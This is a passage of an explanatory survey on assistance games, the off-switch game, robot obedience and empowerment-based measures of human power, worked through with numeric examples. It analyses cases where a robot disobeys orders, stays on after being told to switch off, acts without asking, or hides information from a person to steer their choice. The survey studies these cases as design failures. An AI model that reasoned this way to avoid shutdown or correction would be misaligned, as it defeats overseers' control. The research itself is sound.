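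The true listing would also be better, even without speech, if the second job were worth less than 1 point. The model includes no penalty for lost trust, although a user who discovered the false listing might stop relying on the assistant. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Most users of a real assistant won't know its policy that well.

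### When less information leads to better choices

Speech doesn't remove every reason to interfere. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. One setting is worthless, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points with equal probability. The full manual lists the exact values. A short summary identifies only the better setting, so a person who reads only the summary expects that setting to be worth 4 points.

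A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses correctly 98% of the time after reading the summary. After reading the manual, they choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7 but only 73% when it is worth 1. The average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should provide the summary. Neither player has private information, so a message channel wouldn't change that recommendation.

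The human model accounts for this result. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as more complicated and easier to misinterpret, but its length does not enter the calculation. The extra mistakes occur because the Boltzmann rule assumes that people choose less reliably when the options are close in value. When β is low enough, the manual is the better choice.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding information has both a drawback and a benefit. The person chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for each product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant can't share these numbers, but it can hide products before the person chooses.

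Over 30,000 trials per setting, when the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and so making the choice itself. With a more reliable person, hiding too many products wasted what the person knew. An assistant with no private information did worse with every product it hid. The more private information an assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide some products.

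The averages can be calculated exactly for a person who always picks the best visible product and an assistant that sees the second number for all five. If the assistant hides no products or four, the average is 1.33 points. If it hides two or three, the average is 1.42. If it could tell the person the numbers, the average would be 1.48.

### When the person's actions are orders

Speech can also take the form of orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which the person orders the robot to take a particular action and the robot decides whether to obey. The human action space is a copy of the robot's, so if the robot can do ten things, the person can give ten orders. The robot doesn't know what the person values, but each order gives it some evidence.

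Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. They prove that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the person always gives the best order. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the optimal robot does better on average by occasionally disobeying. As it learns what the person values, it eventually obeys only when the order is the best one. The robot gains more in the long run from helping someone who makes many mistakes, but it learns more slowly because that person's orders are less informative.

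Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot each evening which cupboard to put the plates in. The robot assumes that the person has a permanent favourite, equally likely to be the left or right cupboard, and names it 80% of the time. If the person says "left" twice and then "right", the robot assigns an 80% probability to the left cupboard being the favourite. It therefore puts the plates on the left, despite the latest order. If its model is correct, this gives it an 80% chance of doing what the person wants, compared with 20% if it obeyed.

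But the person may have said "right" because the shelf in the left cupboard has just broken. If the robot's model of what the person values leaves out the state of the shelf, the robot treats a sensible order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error by removing from the robot's model some of the features that determine how much the person values each action. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it still did better than the robot that obeyed every order.

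Some errors in a robot's model of a person's values prevent it from ever following certain orders. Suppose a robot assumes that someone's enjoyment of music either rises or falls steadily with the volume. Under this model, the best volume is always silence or the maximum, so the robot will never conclude that the person wants half volume, no matter how often they order it. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that acts on its best estimate of someone's values will not follow an order unless some set of values in its model makes that order the best choice.

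They suggest a robot that picks whichever values make the person's orders most probable. If any robot that estimates values in their framework would obey the first order, this *maximum-likelihood* robot does too. Its actions also don't depend on how reliable it assumes the person is, because changing that assumption multiplies all its estimated values by the same number, which doesn't change their ranking. A robot that follows the optimal policy for its model may act differently if it assumes the wrong reliability, because it also weighs the orders against its prior beliefs.

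The maximum-likelihood robot can also test its own model. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its model would have chosen the same action based on that order alone. If the model's choices differ from the orders too often, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without the test, and it did just as well in the long run when no features were missing.

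The person in these proofs can only give orders, not explain them or object when the robot disobeys. In the plate example, a second "right" would bring the robot's belief back to 50%, if mistakes are independent. Saying "the shelf is broken" could settle the matter immediately, but only if the robot can understand the sentence and its model includes a reason the shelf matters. Adding speech to the human action space doesn't correct a model that leaves out what the person is talking about.

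### What a useful message requires

In the example with the two computers, the benefit of speech depends on the quality of the messages. Stating the preference gives 11 points and the false listing gives 10.5. The false listing therefore becomes the better policy again if the time and effort of speaking reduce the person's score by more than half a point, or if the assistant takes the message to mean its opposite more than 5% of the time. If everyone says "whichever is best", the message conveys nothing, and an assistant that shows the true listing averages 6 points again.

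Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that asking about every decision would be cumbersome, and they expect people and assistants to misunderstand each other sometimes. A person may also not know the answer yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot helping someone who discovers what they like by trying different options. Asking this person at the start would be of little use, because they might need to try a few options before they could answer.

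The two players may also have to learn what their signals mean. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which the person and the assistant begin without a common language. They give algorithms for both players whose average reward eventually approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

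Adding messages makes this problem larger. With ten possible preferences, ten human actions and ten assistant actions, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. If the person can also send one of ten messages with each action, there are 10¹²⁰. The algorithms avoid checking every pair, but their guarantees still weaken as the number of human actions grows. With ten times as many human actions, the players may need 100,000 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee, ignoring logarithmic factors. If they agree beforehand on how to translate sequences of human actions into assistant policies, they may need only 1,000 times as many.

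These are worst-case guarantees, and an assistant that already understands the person's language can skip much of the learning. The guarantees also require the person to follow a demanding algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do. The algorithm works out a good joint policy from all the person's past preferences and changes it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

Garber and colleagues prove that when a person has an off switch, a limited message channel can make an optimal assistant defer to the person less often, even if the messages are accurate and sending them carries no penalty.

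## What proofs say about the off switch

An off switch adds the action "stop" to the human action space. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot serving a person does better by leaving that action available to them.

In the off-switch game, a robot can take an action at once, tell a person its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or stops it. The action is worth U to both players, and stopping is worth 0. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

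Suppose a kitchen robot finds a pan of soup and considers emptying it. This is worth 10 points if everyone has finished with the soup, which the robot thinks is 60% likely, and −10 if someone meant to eat it later. The robot's options are worth:

- emptying the pan at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
- switching itself off: 0;
- waiting, if the person will stop it exactly when they still want the soup: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

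If the designer leaves "stop" out of the human action space, the person in the robot's model can only let it carry on. Waiting is then worth 2, the same as acting at once. The robot has no reason to wait, and any penalty for delay would make it empty the pan immediately, even if it has a working off switch on its back.

For a person who always decides correctly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting beats the next best option by

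min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) ).

The first term is what the robot would give up by switching itself off, which is 6 in the soup example. The second is the average harm the person prevents, which is 4, so the advantage of waiting is 4 points. This advantage is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly, and zero when the robot is certain which.

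This result requires the robot's model of the human to connect a button press with what the person values, not just to list "stop" as an action. Suppose the model includes the button but treats a press as a random event, like a power cut, that happens half the time whatever the soup is worth. Waiting is then worth 1 point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that under such a model, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options.

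### When the person presses at the wrong time

A real person will sometimes stop a good action or let a bad one through. Call the probabilities of these two mistakes f and m. Waiting in the soup example is then worth

6(1 − f) − 4m.

This is better than acting at once if 6f is less than 4(1 − m), that is, if the value lost to mistaken stops is less than the harm prevented by correct ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) proves that five numbers always determine the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

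Waiting is still worth 3 points if the person stops every bad action and half the good ones. It is worth 2 if the person never presses the button, the same as if the designer had left the button out of the model. If people are reluctant to press the button, an accurate model of them can therefore remove much of the robot's reason to wait.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, and both mistakes are equally likely, a robot that leans towards acting should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. At 60% confidence, the robot should wait for anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. At 95% confidence, it should wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car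 shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

They also analyse a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² · E[q′(U)] − |μ| · P(C),

where q(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, q′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if presses were random. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value. For a person who tosses a coin, the first term is zero and waiting loses |μ|/2. With a mean of 2, that is the one point lost in the power-cut example.

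A robot needs some idea of what the person wants to pick a sensible action to propose, so a designer shouldn't make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy clue about the person's preferences, and found that it was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the clue justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

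### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot compares its own chance of being wrong with the person's, so it needs a fair estimate of both. Suppose it is wrongly certain that nobody wants the soup and assumes that the person errs 1% of the time. It calculates that waiting is worth 9.9 points and acting is worth 10, so it acts. If the true chance that someone wants the soup is still 40%, acting is worth only 2 points and waiting is worth 5.9. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the two conditions for the original result as calibrated uncertainty about the goal and a person whose interventions are sufficiently rational signals of it.

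*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error breaks the first condition. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games, and an AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows what the risky option is worth and gives the robot an order. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it value the −50 outcome at +54.

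A robot with this error prefers the risky option whatever the person says, because it values both possible outcomes at more than 1. In 5% of games the option is also a disaster, which takes 2.5 points off the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative however well the person gives orders. Adding "stop" to the list of orders doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects more from continuing than from stopping. If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to shut down when told, the person can average 0.9 by ordering the safe option and stopping any robot that ignores the order.

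The assumed human action space can also contain the error. The test by Milli and colleagues, in which a robot checks its model against a person's first few orders, can miss it. Carey imagines a person who repeatedly orders the better of two actions, while the robot's model has only one label for both. The robot predicts that label every time, so its model passes the test perfectly. The robot then starts choosing for itself and always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot can't distinguish "stop" from the other action and will keep ignoring the order.

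In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 post written with Freedman, Gleave replies that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that the developers of the original framework never believed it would survive such errors. Others in the discussion suggest making the robot uncertain about the human model as well, by having it consider many possible models. This would help with the overconfident soup robot, but it would help with the merged actions only if at least one model listed them separately. Carey's objection therefore stands where a human action is missing from every model.

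Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to interfere with the module, and Carey shows this is hard to arrange through rewards. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot switch itself off even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly replaces what the robot would have earned leaves it indifferent to shutdown, so trivial gains or losses elsewhere determine what it does.

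*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an AI system might not defer, even without a programming error. The original argument relies on the person's decision being useful information to the system. But the system might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it will learn the person's actual preferences.

A robot can also leave a person no way to correct it when its list of human actions is right but it reads those actions too literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, but the robot assigns that a probability of only 20%.

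If the person puts a block at the side, a robot that assumes the person is ignoring it raises this probability to one third, because that move is also reasonable for the second shape. The robot then puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. It also completes the wrong shape if the person puts a block on top. A robot that assumes the person chose the move for its effect on the robot immediately draws the right conclusion from a block at the side, because someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top. The person has the same two actions in both cases, and whether either one corrects the robot depends only on how the robot interprets it.

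### When "stop" has to mean two things

The original game lasts one round, so switching the robot off loses no future opportunities. Freedman and Gleave extend it to 100 rounds and give the robot two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the action worth −1. The person can answer only "go ahead" or "switch off", and tells it to switch off.

This answer shows that the first action is bad but gives no information about the second. If the robot thinks the second action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, staying on to propose it in the next round is worth 49.5 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. The best policy for this model is therefore to do nothing for one round and then propose the second action, despite the instruction to switch off.

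Freedman and Gleave solve the problem by adding a third reply, "wait", which means "don't do that, but stay on". A person who thinks the robot could still be useful will now say "wait", so the robot can infer from "switch off" that nothing else it might propose is worth doing. It then has no reason to stay on. This solution changes only the list of human replies, not the robot's goal or uncertainty.

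This remedy requires the person to distinguish between the two replies. Someone who shouts "stop" at a robot about to drop a vase may mean either. The person also has to judge plans that cover many rounds, which Freedman and Gleave expect to cause more mistakes. They suggest asking the person only about small, simple actions, one at a time.

The drawback is that the person has to answer many questions. In the soup example, waiting is still best if answering reduces the score by less than 4 points. If the robot is 95% confident, the advantage of waiting falls to 0.5 points, so even a brief interruption may not be worthwhile. Freedman and Gleave point out that a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless. They think it may be better to aim for a robot that asks only when it is uncertain, and still stops whenever someone tells it to, than for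 one that always asks. The original definition counts acting without asking as a failure to defer, even if the person can interrupt the action later.

The person may also decide not to look at a request. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes this decision in the human action space. The AI system chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to oversee it. The off-switch game is the special case in which the person always oversees it. Suppose the soup robot's proposal goes ahead if the person doesn't look at it, and they look with probability v. Waiting is worth 2 + 4v points. If the person looks at one request in ten, waiting is worth 2.4 points, and a model in which they look at every request overestimates its value by 3.6 points.

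### When each side knows something different

In all these models, the person knows everything relevant about the proposed action. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption in the *partially observable off-switch game*. The person and the assistant each see part of the situation, and the assistant still chooses whether to act, wait or switch itself off.

Their main example is about deleting files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has some code for deleting the files, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

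| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The modern code crashes version 1.0. The legacy code merely fails on version 2.0.

If the assistant always waits, a person with version 1.0 should stop the code, because running it has an average payoff of −1, and a person with version 2.0 should allow it, because the average is 2. The overall average payoff is then 1. However, both decisions are wrong for legacy code, which should run on version 1.0 but not on version 2.0. The assistant does better by running legacy code immediately, which is worth 1 point on average, and asking only about modern code, for which the person's answers are always right. This raises the overall average to 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

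| What the model includes | What the assistant does | Average payoff | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human action | Runs legacy code; running or not running modern code scores the same | 0.5 | Calculated from the payoffs above |
| A switch, with an assistant that always waits | Asks about all code | 1 | Garber and colleagues |
| A switch, with the best joint policy | Runs legacy code, asks about modern code | 1.75 | Garber and colleagues |
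| A switch and one two-valued message from either side | Depends on who sends the message | 2 | Calculated from the payoffs above |

Adding "stop" to the human action space gains 1.25 points here, and adding speech gains another 0.25. The assistant's reason for not asking about legacy code also holds when failure is harmful. If legacy code lost more than 3 points when it failed, the best assistant would switch itself off on seeing it, without asking.

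### Who speaks determines who decides

The last row of the table covers two arrangements, both of which earn 2 points. In one, the person tells the assistant which version the computer runs, so the assistant knows everything and can run the code or switch itself off without waiting. In the other, the assistant tells the person which type of code it has, so the person knows everything and the assistant can always wait.

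Garber and colleagues prove in general that if the person can send a different message for everything they might observe, there is a best pair of policies in which the assistant never waits. They also prove that there is one in which the assistant always waits if it can send a different message for everything it might observe. In the original off-switch game, the assistant has no information that the person lacks, so it can always wait under a best pair of policies even without messages.

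Counting how often the assistant waits can therefore misrepresent how much influence the person has. A person who has stated the version number determines whether the code runs just as surely as one who presses a button. But they have to trust the assistant to use what they said, and they don't see the code type before it runs. A designer who wants the person to make the final decision should start by giving the assistant a way to report what it knows.

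A person can also describe their preferences in advance. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person who first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The robot estimates the person's tastes from these comparisons and then makes a new recipe, asks first or does nothing. The person has no incentive to lie, and the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's tastes.

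In their example, the robot is still quite unsure after eight comparisons and much less so after 30. Better communication beforehand therefore gives the robot less reason to ask later. If a conversation raised the soup robot's confidence from 60% to 95%, the advantage of waiting would fall from 4 points to 0.5. This does harm only if the robot has misunderstood, because the conversation has then discouraged it from asking the question that would have revealed the mistake.

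One response is to make the shutdown order a separate part of the person's message. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who sends both their preferences and a yes-or-no instruction to shut down, so the robot doesn't have to work out the instruction from the preferences.

### Why better information can lead to fewer requests

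Extra information or messages never reduce the best payoff the two players can achieve together, because the players can always ignore them. But Garber and colleagues show that with these additions, the best policies may involve waiting less.

In a variant of the file example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant has code of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
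| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, they should allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it otherwise. The assistant always waits, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the full number, they can also allow code on version 1.1, which gains 3 points when the code is type B. But they can't see the type, so they would allow type A there too and lose 2 points. So the best assistant now waits only when the code is type B and runs type A immediately, which raises the average to 1.33.

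Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less often. In another example, an assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs asks the programmer before fixing them unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the average payoff drops from 1.83 to 1.67.

Limited speech is the least obvious case. In the next table, the person sees the row, the assistant sees the column, and all 12 combinations are equally likely. The table adapts an example by Garber and colleagues, with three payoffs changed because in the original, an assistant with two messages can tie for the best score by always waiting.

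| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the best assistant always waits, and the person allows the action only in row 4, for an average payoff of 2.5. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it should use them to say whether it has seen A or B, so that the person can also allow the action in the two squares worth 5. That leaves no message for C. If the assistant waited when it saw C and reused the message for B, the person would allow the action in row 2 and stop it in row 3, the opposite of what is best. The assistant therefore acts on its own when it sees C, and the average rises to 3.25. With a third message, it can always wait again, and the average is 3.58.

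The assistant always waits with no messages, waits two-thirds of the time with two, and always waits with three. In the original example, Garber and colleagues can make the two-message figure as small as they like by making C more common. A designer who adds a few standard notifications and finds that the assistant waits less often can't tell from this alone whether adding them was a mistake or whether the assistant needs more.

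Letting the person send a message can make the assistant wait less or more often. In the file example, it means that the assistant never has to wait. In a larger example with 20 equally likely combinations, letting the person send one of two messages raises the share of cases in which the assistant waits from 20% to 40%, and the average payoff from 1 to 1.3. Without the message, the assistant switches itself off in the other 80% of cases because acting might be disastrous. With the message, it can tell when asking could be worthwhile. "Waiting less" in these proofs can thus mean either that the assistant acts alone more often or that it switches itself off more often, and only the first reduces the person's control over actions that go ahead.

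### A person who ignores the assistant's choice

The best joint policies require the person to learn from being asked. In the file example, the person must infer from a request that the code is modern, because the assistant would have run legacy code without asking. Garber and colleagues also study a person who doesn't make this inference and allows an action whenever its average payoff is positive, given only what the person can see. They consider this more realistic, citing experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two ahead. The assistant's best response to this simpler person can also be computed in polynomial time, whereas finding the best joint policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every large game.

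In the file example, the average is still 1.75, because the person stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0 whether or not they draw any conclusion from the request. When the two sides can speak, a message about the code type adds nothing if the person also ignores what the assistant tells them. But if the person states the version number and the assistant listens, the average still rises to 2. With a user who pays little attention to notifications, adding speech to the human action space is therefore more useful than adding it to the assistant's.

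More information can now also do harm. Garber and colleagues give this example, in which the person sees the row and the assistant sees the column:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

A person who sees the exact row allows the action only in row 1, because row 2 averages −0.5. The assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 0.33. A person who can see only whether it is row 3 allows the action in rows 1 and 2, which together average 0.25. The assistant then asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the average payoff rises to 0.5. The assistant would therefore have an incentive to hide the exact row from the person, much like the assistants that interfere with observations. A person who saw the exact row and understood that the assistant asks only when it sees A would also get 0.5, so the harm comes from the person's failure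 to learn from the request. The examples in which better information leads to fewer requests still hold when the person ignores the assistant's choice.

### Putting deference first

All these results for the partially observable game assume one round, a shared payoff and no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. They also explain that it might matter if an assistant doesn't wait, even when this maximises the payoff, because the payoff may leave out some of what the person cares about. Someone might reasonably want to approve any deletion of their files, and the payoff table for the file example doesn't include that preference.

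A designer can instead make deference a goal in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) gives an assistant five goals: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that this produces corrigible behaviour in the one-round partially observable game, and extends the result to games with several steps.

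In the file example, an assistant that always waited would earn 1 point on average if it couldn't speak, 0.75 less than the best joint policy. If it could tell an attentive person which type of code it had, it would earn the full 2 points and still wait every time.

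## Orders, delegation and stop buttons in measures of human power

An assistant can also try to increase what a person can do, without working out what they want. To do this, it needs a measure of human power to maximise. One such measure is empowerment, the number of bits of influence a person's actions can have on later states. The score depends directly on which human actions the designer counts, so that choice can change what the assistant should do.

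### Clearing a door or waiting for orders

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A person at home can walk to the kitchen or the living room, but boxes block the door to the study. For the next hour, a robot can either clear the boxes or wait for orders. It understands three orders: make tea, bring in the post and start the washing. The person can also choose not to give an order.

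If the robot clears the door, the person can reach three rooms, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If it stands by, the person can choose one of two rooms and one of four results (three jobs or none), which gives eight outcomes, or 3 bits.

| Human actions counted | Robot clears the door | Robot stands by | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | Clear the door |
| Walking and giving orders | 1.58 bits | 3 bits | Stand by |

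The house, the robot and the person are the same in both rows. If the designer leaves orders out of the human action space, the robot moves boxes even when the person asks it for tea.

### An order works only through the robot

Once the door is clear, the person can use it whatever the robot does next. An order has no such effect of its own. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write the link between the person's action and the next state as

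p(s′ | s, a_H) = Σ π_R(a_R | s) P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R),

where the sum runs over the robot's actions and π_R is the robot's policy. If that policy ignores orders, all three orders have the same result as silence, and standing by is worth only 1 bit. If the robot does the right thing 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three results at random, standing by is worth 2.37 bits. Clearing the door becomes the better choice once the robot gets more than about 32% of orders wrong.

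A measure of human power that counts orders requires a model of how the robot will respond to them. This is awkward when the robot uses the measure to choose its own policy, because the value of an order depends on the policy the robot has yet to choose.

The designer must also decide what counts as an outcome. In this model, the person and the robot act at the same time, and the robot's policy depends only on the current state. An order can therefore affect the robot only at the next step, and only if the state includes a record of the order. If that record counts as an outcome, a robot that stores every order and carries out none of them still scores the full 3 bits. If only rooms and jobs count, but the calculation covers only one step, orders add nothing to the score, even if the robot obeys them all.

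The original 2005 definition of empowerment measures influence on the agent's own later sensor readings, so the person's senses matter too. Suppose the person notices when tea arrives but not when the robot brings in the post or starts the washing. They can distinguish only four of the eight outcomes, so standing by is worth 2 bits. A light that shows when the washing machine is running would raise this to 2.58 bits, even though the robot could do no more jobs.

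Even with suitable actions and sensors, empowerment doesn't measure whether people get what they ask for. A robot that brings the post when asked for tea, and tea when asked for the post, still provides 3 bits of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for *goal revelation*, which measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If the controls are rewired so that every goal produces the wrong outcome, goal revelation stays the same, even though the person can no longer attain any goal.

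There is also a proof that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer controls that affect things irrelevant to every goal. For example, a panel that sets a lamp to one of 16 colours gives a person 4 bits of empowerment even if the colour matters to no goal, while a panel that selects among four useful results gives 2.

### Handing work over

Some orders ask the robot to do things the person could have done. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, define delegation using a model in which a user and an assistant take turns to change a shared task. Each has their own observations, internal state and policy. Delegation is possible when both can make the same change to the task, that is, when there are states s and s′ and actions a_U and a_A for which

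p_U(s′ | s, a_U) > 0 and p_A(s′ | s, a_A) > 0.

Gori and colleagues give the example of a tool for sorting objects into categories, where either the user or the assistant can classify an object. The *delegation fraction* is the share of such changes that the assistant makes. If a robot starts the washing on seven evenings and the person starts it on three, the fraction is 0.7. They suggest averaging this fraction over different changes to measure how autonomous a system is.

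The definition doesn't require the person to delegate anything. The fraction would still be 0.7 if the robot started the washing without being asked, or after being told not to. To distinguish these cases, a designer would have to add "you do it" to the human action space and record whether the person had said it. An action for taking the job back would also be useful.

Gori and colleagues use *augmentation* for an assistant that can bring about states the user cannot reach at all. Empowerment usually rewards this more than delegation. Suppose a person has time for one of three jobs in the next hour, or none, which gives four outcomes and 2 bits. A robot can also do one job on request:

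- If it can do the same three jobs, the two of them can finish no jobs, any one or any two. That makes seven outcomes, or 2.81 bits.
- If it can do three jobs that the person can't, there are 16 outcomes, or 4 bits.

If the person had time to do all three of their own jobs, handing some to the robot would not add to the outcomes they could achieve. The robot would get no credit for letting them go to bed early unless the designer also counted what the person did with the time saved.

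Gori and colleagues use the term *modulation* for cases where the user can affect the task only through the assistant, as when software converts mouse movements into cursor movements. A person who can control their home only by voice is in this position. All their influence on the home depends on the assistant's policy, so a model that leaves speech out of their actions assigns them no power over the home.

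### Counting goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a human power metric based on the goals a person could attain. A goal is a set of states in which something the person might want is true. For each possible goal g, the metric asks how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. This *goal-attainment capability* is

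- 1 if the goal already holds;
- 0 if the interaction has ended without it;
- γ times the average capability in the next state otherwise.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The average depends on the robot's policy and on the human model, which can include mistakes, habits, social norms and beliefs about the robot. The robot doesn't estimate which goal the person has.

Individual power adds up the capabilities:

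I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where C is the capability, the sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ is greater than 1. If a person can attain any of k goals with certainty, their power is log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. Two goals that the person can attain with certainty are then worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

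In the example of the blocked door, if each combination of a room and a job is a possible goal and there is no discounting, standing by lets the person attain two goals without speaking and six by giving an order. If the human model predicts that someone who wants a job done will ask for it with probability v, and the robot obeys, the person's power is log₂(2 + 6v²). This exceeds the 1.58 bits from clearing the door if v is above 41%. Below that, the robot should clear the door even though orders are in the human action space. A robot that maximizes empowerment would still stand by, however rarely the person speaks.

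Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power in a one-step choice is at least as high as empowerment if every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person is perfectly rational. This may not hold if the modelled person makes mistakes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, goal revelation and individual power in random one-step environments and found that they agreed on the best state at only about the rate of a coin toss. Heitzig also worked on this comparison, so it isn't an independent assessment of individual power.

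With several people, the robot also has to weigh one person's power against another's. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) shows in simulated gridworlds that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment can significantly reduce another's. Heitzig and Potham's combined score gives more weight to people with less power. At one setting, taking away someone's last yes-or-no choice outweighs any gain to one other person who already has such a choice.

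### How many options, and how many questions

A robot maximising empowerment would offer a person as many different actions as it could. Heitzig and Potham prove that their metric often recommends a shorter menu. They consider a Boltzmann-rational person choosing among k options, each of which attains a different goal. The person picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose. The best menu has about

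k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six, and the person picks the right one 60% of the time. Their power is then 1.09 bits. A menu of 20 options would give 0.65 bits, hardly more than the 0.63 bits from a menu of two. Empowerment would value the 20 options at 4.32 bits.

The recommended number of options depends heavily on the human model. If β is 5, the best menu has about 147 options. The calculation also assumes that a person is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. This may exaggerate the difficulty of a long list of spoken commands, since someone who wants tea is unlikely to ask for the washing by mistake.

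Mistakes also give the robot a reason to check an order before obeying it. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the person wants the robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer at each step with probability ε. The robot decides in advance how many matching answers it needs, counting the original order. If the answers don't match, they start again. When the robot requires k matching answers, the person's capability for either goal is

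γ^k (1 − ε)^k / [1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)].

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 10% error rate, the capabilities are:

| Questions before obeying | Capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.891 |
| One | 0.964 |
| Two | 0.958 |

The robot should therefore ask once. A higher error rate can justify more questions, but only up to a point, because people also make mistakes when confirming. Under the formula, the best number of questions is two at an error rate of 30% but falls back to one at 48%.

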